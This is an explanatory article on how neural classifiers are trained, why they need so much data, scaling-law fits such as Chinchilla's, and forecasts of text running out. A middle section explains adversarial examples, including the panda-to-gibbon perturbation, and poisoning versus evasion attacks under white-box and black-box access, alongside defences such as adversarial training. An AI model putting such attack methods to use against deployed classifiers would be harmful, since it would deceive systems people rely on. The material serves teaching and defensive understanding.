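# Neural networks' need for data and computing power, and their weakness to adversarially generated inputs

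## How a classifier is trained, and what data, compute and adversarial inputs mean

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions or billions. These values are set by a training procedure rather than by programmers. The procedure repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures how wrong its answers are and corrects the values slightly. Deep neural networks are used to recognise faces and transcribe speech, and as the language models behind chatbots.

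Neural networks have three well-known drawbacks. They need far more examples than a person does to learn the same distinction, and training them takes a great deal of computation. People can also often deceive a trained network on purpose, sometimes by changing an image so little that nobody would notice. Making a network hard to deceive generally takes even more data and computation.

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" for a photograph or "3" for a handwritten digit.

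### One image, one prediction, one correction

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour). The network consists of small computing units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) gives the output of one unit as

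y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and σ is the activation function. Most units also add a constant, the bias, before applying σ. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and N stands for how many there are. Units stand in layers, each layer feeding the next. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, reserve the word "deep" for networks with more than one of them.

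A classifier with a single unit can show how training works. Suppose it must tell images with a bright top from images with a bright bottom. One image has four pixels, with brightness values of 0.9 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.2 in the bottom row, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier has four weights and no bias. Its activation function is the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, used here as the probability of "bright top". Training starts from random weights, say 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

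The weighted sum is 0.09 − 0.16 + 0.03 + 0.02 = −0.02, which the sigmoid turns into 0.495. The untrained classifier therefore gives the two classes nearly equal probability.

The next step is to measure the error with a number called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The correct label here is "bright top", so the loss is −ln 0.495 = 0.703. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, while a probability of 0.01 would give 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

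The next step is to correct the weights. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose a little, and the list of these rates is called the gradient. For this unit and label, each weight's rate is (0.495 − 1) times its pixel, or about −0.45, −0.40, −0.05 and −0.10. All four are negative, so raising any of the weights would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its rate and to a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.55, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20. The weights on the two bright pixels move most because those pixels had the most influence on the answer. The classifier now gives "bright top" a probability of 0.68 on the same image, and the loss has dropped to 0.39.

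Training a full-sized network repeats this cycle an enormous number of times, with two refinements. Backpropagation calculates the rates for weights in the hidden layers by tracing the error backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Stochastic gradient descent computes each correction from a small random batch of examples, because going through the whole collection before every step would be far too slow. The procedure can settle in a local minimum, a set of parameter values that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere, but in practice the results on large data sets are often very good.

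AlexNet is the image classifier whose success in 2012 started the current period of deep learning. It had 60 million parameters, and its training set held roughly a million images in about a thousand categories, according to Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*. One full pass through a training set, about a million images for AlexNet, is an epoch. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The four-pixel classifier used four multiplications and three additions to compute its weighted sum, or seven FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used for all the predictions and corrections.

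Language models closely fit the same scheme. Their unit of data is the token, a word or piece of a word, and they are usually trained to predict the next token from a fixed vocabulary, which is classification with a very long list of categories. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Developers can therefore begin with pretraining, a broad first stage on huge amounts of unlabelled text, and reuse the resulting model for many tasks. D stands for the number of tokens or examples in training. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict the loss from N, D and compute.

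### Generalisation

The goal of training is generalisation, which means success on inputs that were not in the training set. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this, because a network with enough parameters can nearly memorise them and still be useless on anything new. Developers therefore hold back some examples, called the test set, from training and judge the network by its accuracy on them.

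How well a network handles a new input depends on how that input relates to the training examples. In 1997, Marcus trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, so that the correct answer to 12 was 12. Every number in training was even. The networks copied most even numbers correctly, including some that were absent from training, but given 15, they answered 14. Even numbers always end in a binary 0, so no training example had required a 1 in the last place. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus calls filling gaps between known examples interpolation, and going beyond the region they cover extrapolation.

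A test set of even numbers would have given these networks a nearly perfect score. Test sets of photographs can have similar gaps, which are harder to spot. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, recall that fish were easy to detect in an early image collection called Caltech101 because no other object in it had water behind it. They also describe a test in which researchers showed a trained object detector a computer-generated sofa from different camera angles. From one side, with the camera 30 degrees up, the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, was 1.0. From the same side at 60 degrees, it was 0.1. Yuille and Liu suspect that the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints. High accuracy on a test set is therefore evidence of how well a network handles inputs like those in the test set, but only weak evidence of how well it handles others.

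### Inputs built to deceive

The sofa detector failed by accident, but someone can also make a classifier fail on purpose by building an adversarial example, which is an input that the classifier gets wrong but a person would still label correctly. The classifier under attack is called the target classifier.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the standard definition in symbols. Let x be an ordinary image, x′ the altered one, f the classifier's answer and o the answer a person would give. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

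‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′)

An adversarial input differs only slightly from an original that the classifier labeled correctly. A person sees the same thing in both, but the classifier gets the altered version wrong. The perturbation bound, ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. The most common measure, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.1, the first pixel of the four-pixel image can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0, and all four pixels can change at once. Other measures are the straight-line distance between the two images (L2) and the number of altered pixels (L0).

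The bound is partly a convenience, because researchers can assume that a tiny change leaves the true label the same, without asking anyone. Song and colleagues drop the bound and speak of unrestricted adversarial examples, which need not resemble any existing image, as long as people recognise them and the classifier misclassifies them. Without the bound, the true label can no longer be assumed, so someone has to check what people see in the images.

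*The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog by François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library, includes a well-known example of the bounded kind. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's parameters, whereas making the pattern keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to change the pixels.

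How much harm an attacker can do depends on when the attack takes place and what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, separates poisoning attacks, which tamper with the data or the model during training, from evasion attacks, which give a trained model adversarial examples. Only evasion concerns the weakness described here. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which in practice mainly means its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's layout but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, since few companies would give an attacker their parameters, but NIST defends its use as a test against the worst case. A defence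 that works only when the attacker lacks the parameters may fail if they leak.

Adversarial training, one of the two main defences, applies attacks to the training images and trains the classifier on the altered images with their correct labels. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated bound can alter the classifier's answer. Researchers usually measure a defence by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack.

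### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces images rather than labeling them as a classifier does. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the method in 2014. It trains two networks side by side. The generator, G, takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, is a classifier with two categories. It takes an image and returns the probability that the image came from the training set rather than the generator.

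The training photographs aren't paired with the lists of random numbers given to the first network, so there is no correct output to compare its pictures with and no obvious loss. The second network, the discriminator, provides a loss. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this as turning a problem without labels into an ordinary supervised one, with "real" and "fake" as the labels.

A round of training goes like this:

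1. Draw a batch of latent vectors and run them through the generator to get fake images. Draw a batch of real images of the same size.
2. Adjust the discriminator's parameters so that its output rises on the real images and falls on the fakes.
3. Draw new latent vectors and run them through both networks. Holding the discriminator fixed, adjust the generator's parameters so that the discriminator's output on the fakes rises.

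In the second step, the discriminator learns what currently distinguishes real images from generated ones, perhaps a blurred edge or an odd colour. In the third step, backpropagation carries that information through the discriminator into the generator, which changes to remove the difference. The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient and never receives a real photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the contest as a single formula:

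min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means the average, taken over real images x in the first term and over latent vectors z in the second. Suppose the discriminator gives real images a 0.9 probability of being real and fakes a 0.2 probability. Then V = ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. Training the discriminator pushes V up towards 0, its value for a perfect discriminator, while training the generator pushes V down.

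For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p_data/(p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the frequencies of an image among real and generated ones. If a certain kind of picture is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones, the best discriminator returns 3/4. Once the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, it returns 1/2 for every image, and the formula's value, V, equals −ln 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V any generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only an exact match reaches it. Their proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and they acknowledge that it does not cover the finite networks used in practice.

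Training is harder in practice. Early on, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. At D(G(z)) = 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) is only about 1 in magnitude, while the slope of log D is 100, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. The two networks must also improve at a similar pace. Even when they do, the generator may undergo mode collapse, which Bauer and Bindschaedler describe as repeatedly producing a few high-scoring outputs and losing the variety of the training data.

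Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for making images, use a single network without a discriminator. Training adds noise to real images and teaches the network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to the constant contest between generator and discriminator during training. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2020) compares the two to a counterfeiter and the police. In "adversarial example", the adversary is a person, or a program acting for one, who attacks somebody's classifier. The original GAN paper noted that people sometimes confused GANs with adversarial examples. It explained that an adversarial example is made by optimising a classifier's input directly, and is not a way of training a generator.

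Goodfellow was prominent in research on both GANs and adversarial examples, which probably added to the confusion between them. VentureBeat's 2017 article *Understanding the limits of deep learning* introduces him as the inventor of GANs and in the same sentence credits him with showing that adversarial examples can trick networks. That may be accurate, but a newcomer could conclude that he used GANs to show this.

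A GAN image is an adversarial example only if somebody makes or selects it because a separate target classifier gets it wrong while people still see what it shows. A GAN trained on photographs of cats ordinarily makes pictures that a decent animal classifier will label "cat". Such a picture may have got past the GAN's discriminator, but the discriminator judges whether an image is real or generated, not what it shows. Song and colleagues first trained a GAN in the normal way. They then searched through its latent vectors for images that a chosen target classifier mislabelled, and paid human workers to say what the images showed.

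Adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks (GANs) have one real link, which Goodfellow and colleagues noticed at the time. Adversarial examples show that a classifier can assign an image to a category with high confidence even when the image has none of that category's visible features. A GAN's discriminator is a classifier, so the generator might produce images that the discriminator accepts as real but that look wrong to people, which would make training inefficient.

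### The critiques of 2017 and 2018

Several critical essays written about five years after AlexNet complained about both neural networks' need for data and their vulnerability to deceptive inputs. In a post for Keras, Chollet argued that deep networks manage only "local generalization" and need training examples that densely cover every situation they will meet. He said a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and need only one or a few. He cited the panda image as evidence that networks do not see as people do. He also predicted that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into working code, but language models have since done this.

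Camilleri and Prescott made similar complaints about deep learning in robotics in *Analysing the Limitations of Deep Learning for Developmental Robotics* (July 2017). They noted that small firms often cannot gather enough data to train a useful model, and that adversarial inputs are a serious obstacle for machines, such as driverless cars, that must by law show a high level of safety.

Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published the best-known of these essays in January 2018. It lists ten problems. The first is that deep learning is "data hungry". A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one, whereas a network works best with thousands or millions of examples. The ninth problem is that networks are easily fooled. Marcus cites cases in which networks mistook lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs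 and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and observes that four years of research had found no robust solution.

He traces both problems to the failure in his 1997 experiment: networks do well near their training data and break down further from it. This is a persuasive explanation of why networks need so much data, but a less persuasive one of adversarial examples, at least as it stands, because the altered panda image has almost the same pixels as an ordinary panda photograph. If the altered image is far from the training data, it must be far by some measure other than the difference between pixels.

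Researchers replied to Marcus's essay within days. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich objected that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs labelled examples. Pretraining on unlabelled text later showed that LeCun had a point about labels. But Marcus had already considered unsupervised learning in his essay and expected that it would not reduce the amount of data needed, and he was right about that.

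These criticisms rarely concern computation. Camilleri and Prescott mention it once, when they call it an illusion that more depth, data and computing power can solve any task. Marcus, like Yuille and Liu, saw growing computer power as part of the reason deep learning had started to work at all. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) does list heavy computation as a problem, along with the data that networks need in order to generalise and their lack of robustness to perturbations. It attributes the heavy computation to the many training iterations that a poorly understood optimisation procedure requires.

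## Why neural networks need so many examples

The critics of 2017 and 2018 complained that networks need thousands or millions of examples, but they did not say how fast that need grows as results improve. Developers of language models have since measured this. They need roughly 5 to 12 times as much data to halve the error that comes from having too little data, and 5 to 12 times as much again to halve what remains.

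### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One formula fitted their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

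- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. Text is partly unpredictable: after "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "window", and even an ideal model can only give each of them a probability.
- A/N^α is the extra loss of a network with only N parameters, however well its developers train it.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. This is the data term.

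The constants in the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

To halve the data term, D^β must double, so D must grow by a factor of 2^(1/β), or 11.9 when β = 0.28. Halving Chinchilla's data term would take about 17 trillion training tokens and lower its loss only from 1.94 to 1.86. Halving it again would take about 200 trillion tokens.

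These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated them from 245 training runs. They did not have the original measurements, so they read each run's loss from the colour of its dot on a published chart. Their best fit was E = 1.82, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With that β, halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much data, or about 9 trillion tokens for Chinchilla.

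One cause was that the program searching for the best constants stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The other was that the paper printed rounded constants. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, because the exponent applies to such a large number.

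The refit also has weaknesses. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that used very little data for the size of the model, and including them raises β to 0.452. The value of β also depends on the training text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same formula to small models (14 million to 600 million parameters) trained on a newer collection of text, and found β = 0.435.

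| Fit | β | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.28 | 11.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.2849 | 11.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3658 | 6.7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 0.452 | 4.6 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.435 | 4.9 times |

The original constants and the refit give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97. But under the original constants, 0.163 of that loss comes from limited data, compared with only 0.075 under the refit. A formula can therefore describe existing models well and still be off by a factor of two on the benefit of more data.

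Extrapolation makes this worse. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for all the constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended each fit to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The original Chinchilla paper's advice on dividing a budget between model size and data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it.

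The formula's shape is also only approximately right. It adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which cut the average prediction error on the largest runs in their own experiments from 5.2% to 0.7%.

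Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula fails when there is very little data. For a single training token, it gives a loss above 400, whereas a model that has learned nothing and guesses evenly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The formula also does not distinguish new text from repeated text, which matters once new text runs short.

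Even so, β is below 0.5 in every row of the table. An exponent of exactly 0.5 is the rate at which random error shrinks when one averages over more measurements, and at that rate halving the error takes four times the data. Language models need somewhat more, for at least three reasons.

### Few built-in assumptions

Because a neural network starts with random weights and a very general structure, it has to learn from examples even the regularities its designers could have stated in a sentence. The small networks in Marcus's 1997 experiment, for example, had separate weights for each binary digit, so learning to copy the other digits taught them nothing about copying the last one.

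Designers can build some regularities into a network. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same weights at every position, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of a photograph. In theory, if n different transformations of an input all leave the right answer unchanged, a network with that symmetry built in should need only 1/n as many examples, because each example stands for n. For instance, a ship seen from above is still a ship after any number of quarter turns, so a network designed to treat its four orientations alike should need a quarter as many photographs.

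In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested this on a toy problem in which tiny networks classified points in a ring by a petal pattern that repeated n times per turn. The saving in examples from building in the right symmetry grew with n at roughly the predicted rate, though the most cautious uncertainty estimate includes no effect. The evidence was clearer that networks with the wrong symmetry built in, which averaged over rotations by the wrong angle, did worse than networks with none. This is a serious risk for a designer who isn't sure which assumptions hold.

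Experiments with molecular data give stronger evidence. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network to predict these energies and forces, using a collection of 34 million molecular structures. The data exponent β was 0.31 for a network without built-in symmetry and 0.75 for the one with the richest treatment of rotation. Halving the data term would take 9.4 times as much data for the first network and 2.5 times as much for the second. The networks also differ in other ways, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap.

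Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained the unconstrained network on rotated copies of each molecule to see whether it could learn the symmetry instead. Its data exponent rose only slightly, while each example took six times as much computation.

These results go against a common view in the field, computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods at large scale usually overtake methods with human knowledge built in. The right assumptions for molecules are known exactly from physics. But nobody can write down every change that leaves the meaning of a sentence the same, so developers of language models mostly rely on general networks and a great deal of text.

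### High-dimensional inputs

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. If each pixel in the previous section's four-pixel image could take ten brightness levels, there would be 10,000 possible images, few enough to collect and label. A 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image of a handwritten digit has 2^784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits.

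Text has the same problem. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences, more than twenty times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text.

Neural networks could not learn if they had to see every possible input. Deep networks do well because they pick up the structure of the small fraction of inputs that occur in practice. Nearly all of the 2^784 possible images look like static, and nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish. The remaining question is how much data a network needs to learn the structure of the rest.

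Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, worked out an answer from two measurable properties of text. Their argument runs as follows, with figures for a collection of simple children's stories:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−0.88.
2. A sample of text shows such a link only if it is stronger than the random noise in the sample. The noise shrinks as 1/√D, so a network needs 3.4 times as much text to make use of tokens twice as far back.
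3. Tokens further back help less and less. The remaining uncertainty about the next token, above the part that no context can remove, falls as n^−0.325.
4. Together, these give a data exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185.

For Wikipedia articles, the same calculation gives 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained language models of two standard designs, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates, with no constants adjusted to fit. An exponent of 0.185 means that halving the avoidable loss takes more than 40 times as much text. That is far worse than the figures in the table, but the tests used small collections of text and covered links across only a few tens of tokens, so the numbers may not apply to models trained on trillions of tokens.

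If the theory is right, part of the need for data comes from language itself, because distant words are only weakly related and detecting a weak relation takes a lot of text. But Cagnetta and colleagues do not think this limit applies to every possible learner. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks did better than the theory allows because of their built-in symmetry. There may be a better design for language that nobody has found yet.

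### Rare cases

A neural network cannot work out some things from other examples. A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, with different species, in flight or on a branch, close up or far away, in sun or fog. A few kinds are common, but many are rare, and statisticians call the rare ones the long tail.

Under Zipf's law, often used to describe data with a few common kinds of case and many rare ones, the second most frequent kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds, the ten most common make up 26% of all cases. The next 90 kinds add 20%, the next 900 another 20% and the next 9,000 another 20%. Each additional 20% therefore takes ten times as many kinds as the one before, and each of those kinds is about a tenth as frequent. A developer needs about three million examples to have a 95% chance of including a kind that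 occurs once in a million cases.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses the long tail of rare kinds of example to explain why networks memorise their training data, including mislabelled images. In a training set of n examples, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of about 1 in n, so they will probably appear again, and remembering their labels helps. Others are flukes or mistakes that will never recur. A learner can't tell the two apart from a single example. Ignoring all such examples would discard the useful ones, so the best policy is to memorise them all.

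When 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds under Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Feldman calculated that failing to fit these one-off examples would raise a learner's error rate by about 7 percentage points. The best achievable error is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

Feldman and a colleague tested this mathematical model the following year. Feldman's measure of memorisation is the probability that the network classifies an example correctly when it was in the training set, minus the probability when it was not. A photograph of an ordinary robin scores near 0, because the network can learn to recognise it from other photographs of robins. The score is near 1 for a photograph that the network gets right only if it was trained on it.

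Measuring exactly how much training on an image helps a network label that same image would require retraining the network without each image in turn. To estimate it, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on random selections of 70% of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They then compared how often networks labelled an image correctly when they had trained on it and when they had not. For about 32% of the images, training on the image raised the chance of a correct label by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images from the training set lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing equally many images at random.

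That difference is modest, but they also looked for individual test images that depended on a memorised training image. They found 1,462, nearly 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, accuracy depended strongly on only one training image, even though the network had a million other photographs to learn from. In most of these pairs, the test image and the training image looked alike.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the 2022 results as support but cautions that the theoretical settings may not carry over to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks can combine rare features they memorised separately, so a memorised example may help with more than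 examples of its own kind.

The long tail might explain why the data term follows a power law, if what a network has to learn comes in pieces with Zipf-like frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues mention this idea but also cite a 2026 experiment in which power laws appeared even though the training data had no such tail. The long tail is probably one cause among several.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

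Children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), so a ten-year-old has heard 20 million to 70 million. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion words is 14,000 to 50,000 times what the ten-year-old has heard.

The scaling law can estimate how a standard model would do with 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child gets. The data term would be about 2.4 with the original constants and 2.5 with the refit. On average, the model would give the correct next token less than a tenth of the probability it would give after training on unlimited text. This estimate is rough because the smallest training runs used to fit the formula had 5 billion tokens.

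A count of the words a child hears leaves out the other information the child gets. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at a cup, reaching for it or dropping it, and can ask what something is called. Sight can't fully explain why children need fewer words than neural networks, though, because children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a network starts with random weights. Unlike a long training run, evolution could pass on very little stored experience. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Children must therefore inherit something closer to a good network design and learning procedure, which are the built-in assumptions that artificial networks lack.

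Researchers have long disputed how much of this inheritance is specific to language. Noam Chomsky argued in 1980 that children could not learn grammar solely from the sentences they hear, while others thought the patterns in those sentences might be enough. Language models have shown that a general learner can acquire grammar from text, but not that it can do so from as few words as a child encounters.

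There is also a bias in the other direction, because part of the extra text goes into knowledge that children never acquire. Chinchilla's training text included books, news, Wikipedia and computer code, and no ten-year-old has learned as much about tax law or programming as a current model has.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, makes the comparison fairer by fixing both the amount of text and the skill tested. Teams train models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words, and the organisers test mainly grammar. A child in a very talkative home hears about 100 million words by the age of 14. More than half of the standard training collection is transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% comes from sources made for or suitable for children.

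The gap between children and neural networks is real, but a ratio such as 14,000 is a poor measure of how much worse the networks are at learning. Children and networks have different senses and different starting points, and they end up knowing different things.

### Whether the need for data is a defect

Marcus considered the need for data a basic fault, as his "schmister" example showed. TechTalks' *The limits and challenges of deep learning*, an article about his essay, adds an everyday example. At six, its author played Super Mario Bros. for a couple of hours and could then apply the game's rules to other platform games, whereas game-playing programs of the time had to learn every game from scratch.

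The usual reply is that a model needs so many examples only once, in pretraining, after which it can learn a new task from few examples or none. In *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe this as the normal process, in which pretraining uses most of the computing power and developers then adapt the model with comparatively small, carefully chosen data sets.

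Developers can adapt a trained model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of that task. A popular version, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of small matrices for each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that can mean adjusting about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. LoRA works because a new task usually requires only a simple change to the weights, even in a complex model. A model fine-tuned on many kinds of written instructions can often follow instructions for tasks that were not included in that training. In few-shot learning, developers leave the weights unchanged and put a few worked examples into the prompt.

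Few-shot learning already worked well in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. With five sample questions from the relevant subject in each prompt, it answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Current models do much better, and they can apply a definition such as Marcus's "schmister" as soon as they read it, so his criticism no longer holds on this point.

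Pretraining helps because it addresses all three causes of the need for data in advance. The model has already learned general regularities, reduced the vast space of possible inputs to useful features, and been trained on many rare cases. It then needs only a few new examples to identify which of the things it has learned are relevant. But pretraining itself requires a lot of data. If Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were divided equally among a million tasks, each task would still account for 1.4 million.

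The fits in the table support the critics, since even the most favourable of them implies more than four times the data for each halving. The molecule experiments also support them, because the symmetric network's better design reduced the data needed for the same improvement, without any pretraining. The language statistics of Cagnetta and colleagues support the other side, because they suggest that some of the need for data would remain for any network of the current kinds, whatever its details.

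In practice, much depends on whether suitable pretraining data exists. It does for text and ordinary photographs, but Bryant and Liu list fields where it is much harder to obtain. To train a network that imitates a physical simulation, somebody has to run the slow simulation for every example. Medical images need labels from specialists, and a program that learns by trial and error has to carry out every trial. In such fields, the answer that developers need to gather the pretraining data only once is of limited help, because nobody has gathered it yet.

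## Training when fresh data runs short

Pretraining has worked best on text because there was so much of it, but even text is limited. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. A developer whose compute grows that fast will eventually have more than it can use on new text.

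### How much text there is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has made the main estimates of how much text is available. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for using good text more than once.

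They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence. The date depends partly on how much text developers use per parameter. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, the stock would last until about 2028. But many developers overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the stock would last until 2027, and at 2,000 only until 2025.

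In 2022, the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast was right about demand but underestimated supply. It put the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 exceeded that in April 2024, with 15 trillion, according to Epoch AI's list of training sets. The forecast assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated sources do, which raised the estimate of supply fivefold. Evidence that developers can reuse text raised it by a further factor of two to five.

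The 2024 forecast is harder to check. Epoch AI finds that language training sets have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year, and it lists a 36-trillion-token set for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026. Some published sets are much smaller, such as the 30 trillion tokens Microsoft (2026) used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. But the companies with the strongest models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so nobody outside them knows how much of the stock they have used.

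Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic has not levelled off, as it should have if a shortage of fresh data were holding them back. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Anthropic's loss has also fallen, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These curves do not separate the effect of data from that of better methods or more compute. OpenAI measured its loss on its own computer code, so the acceleration may not extend to ordinary prose.

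### Repeating the same text

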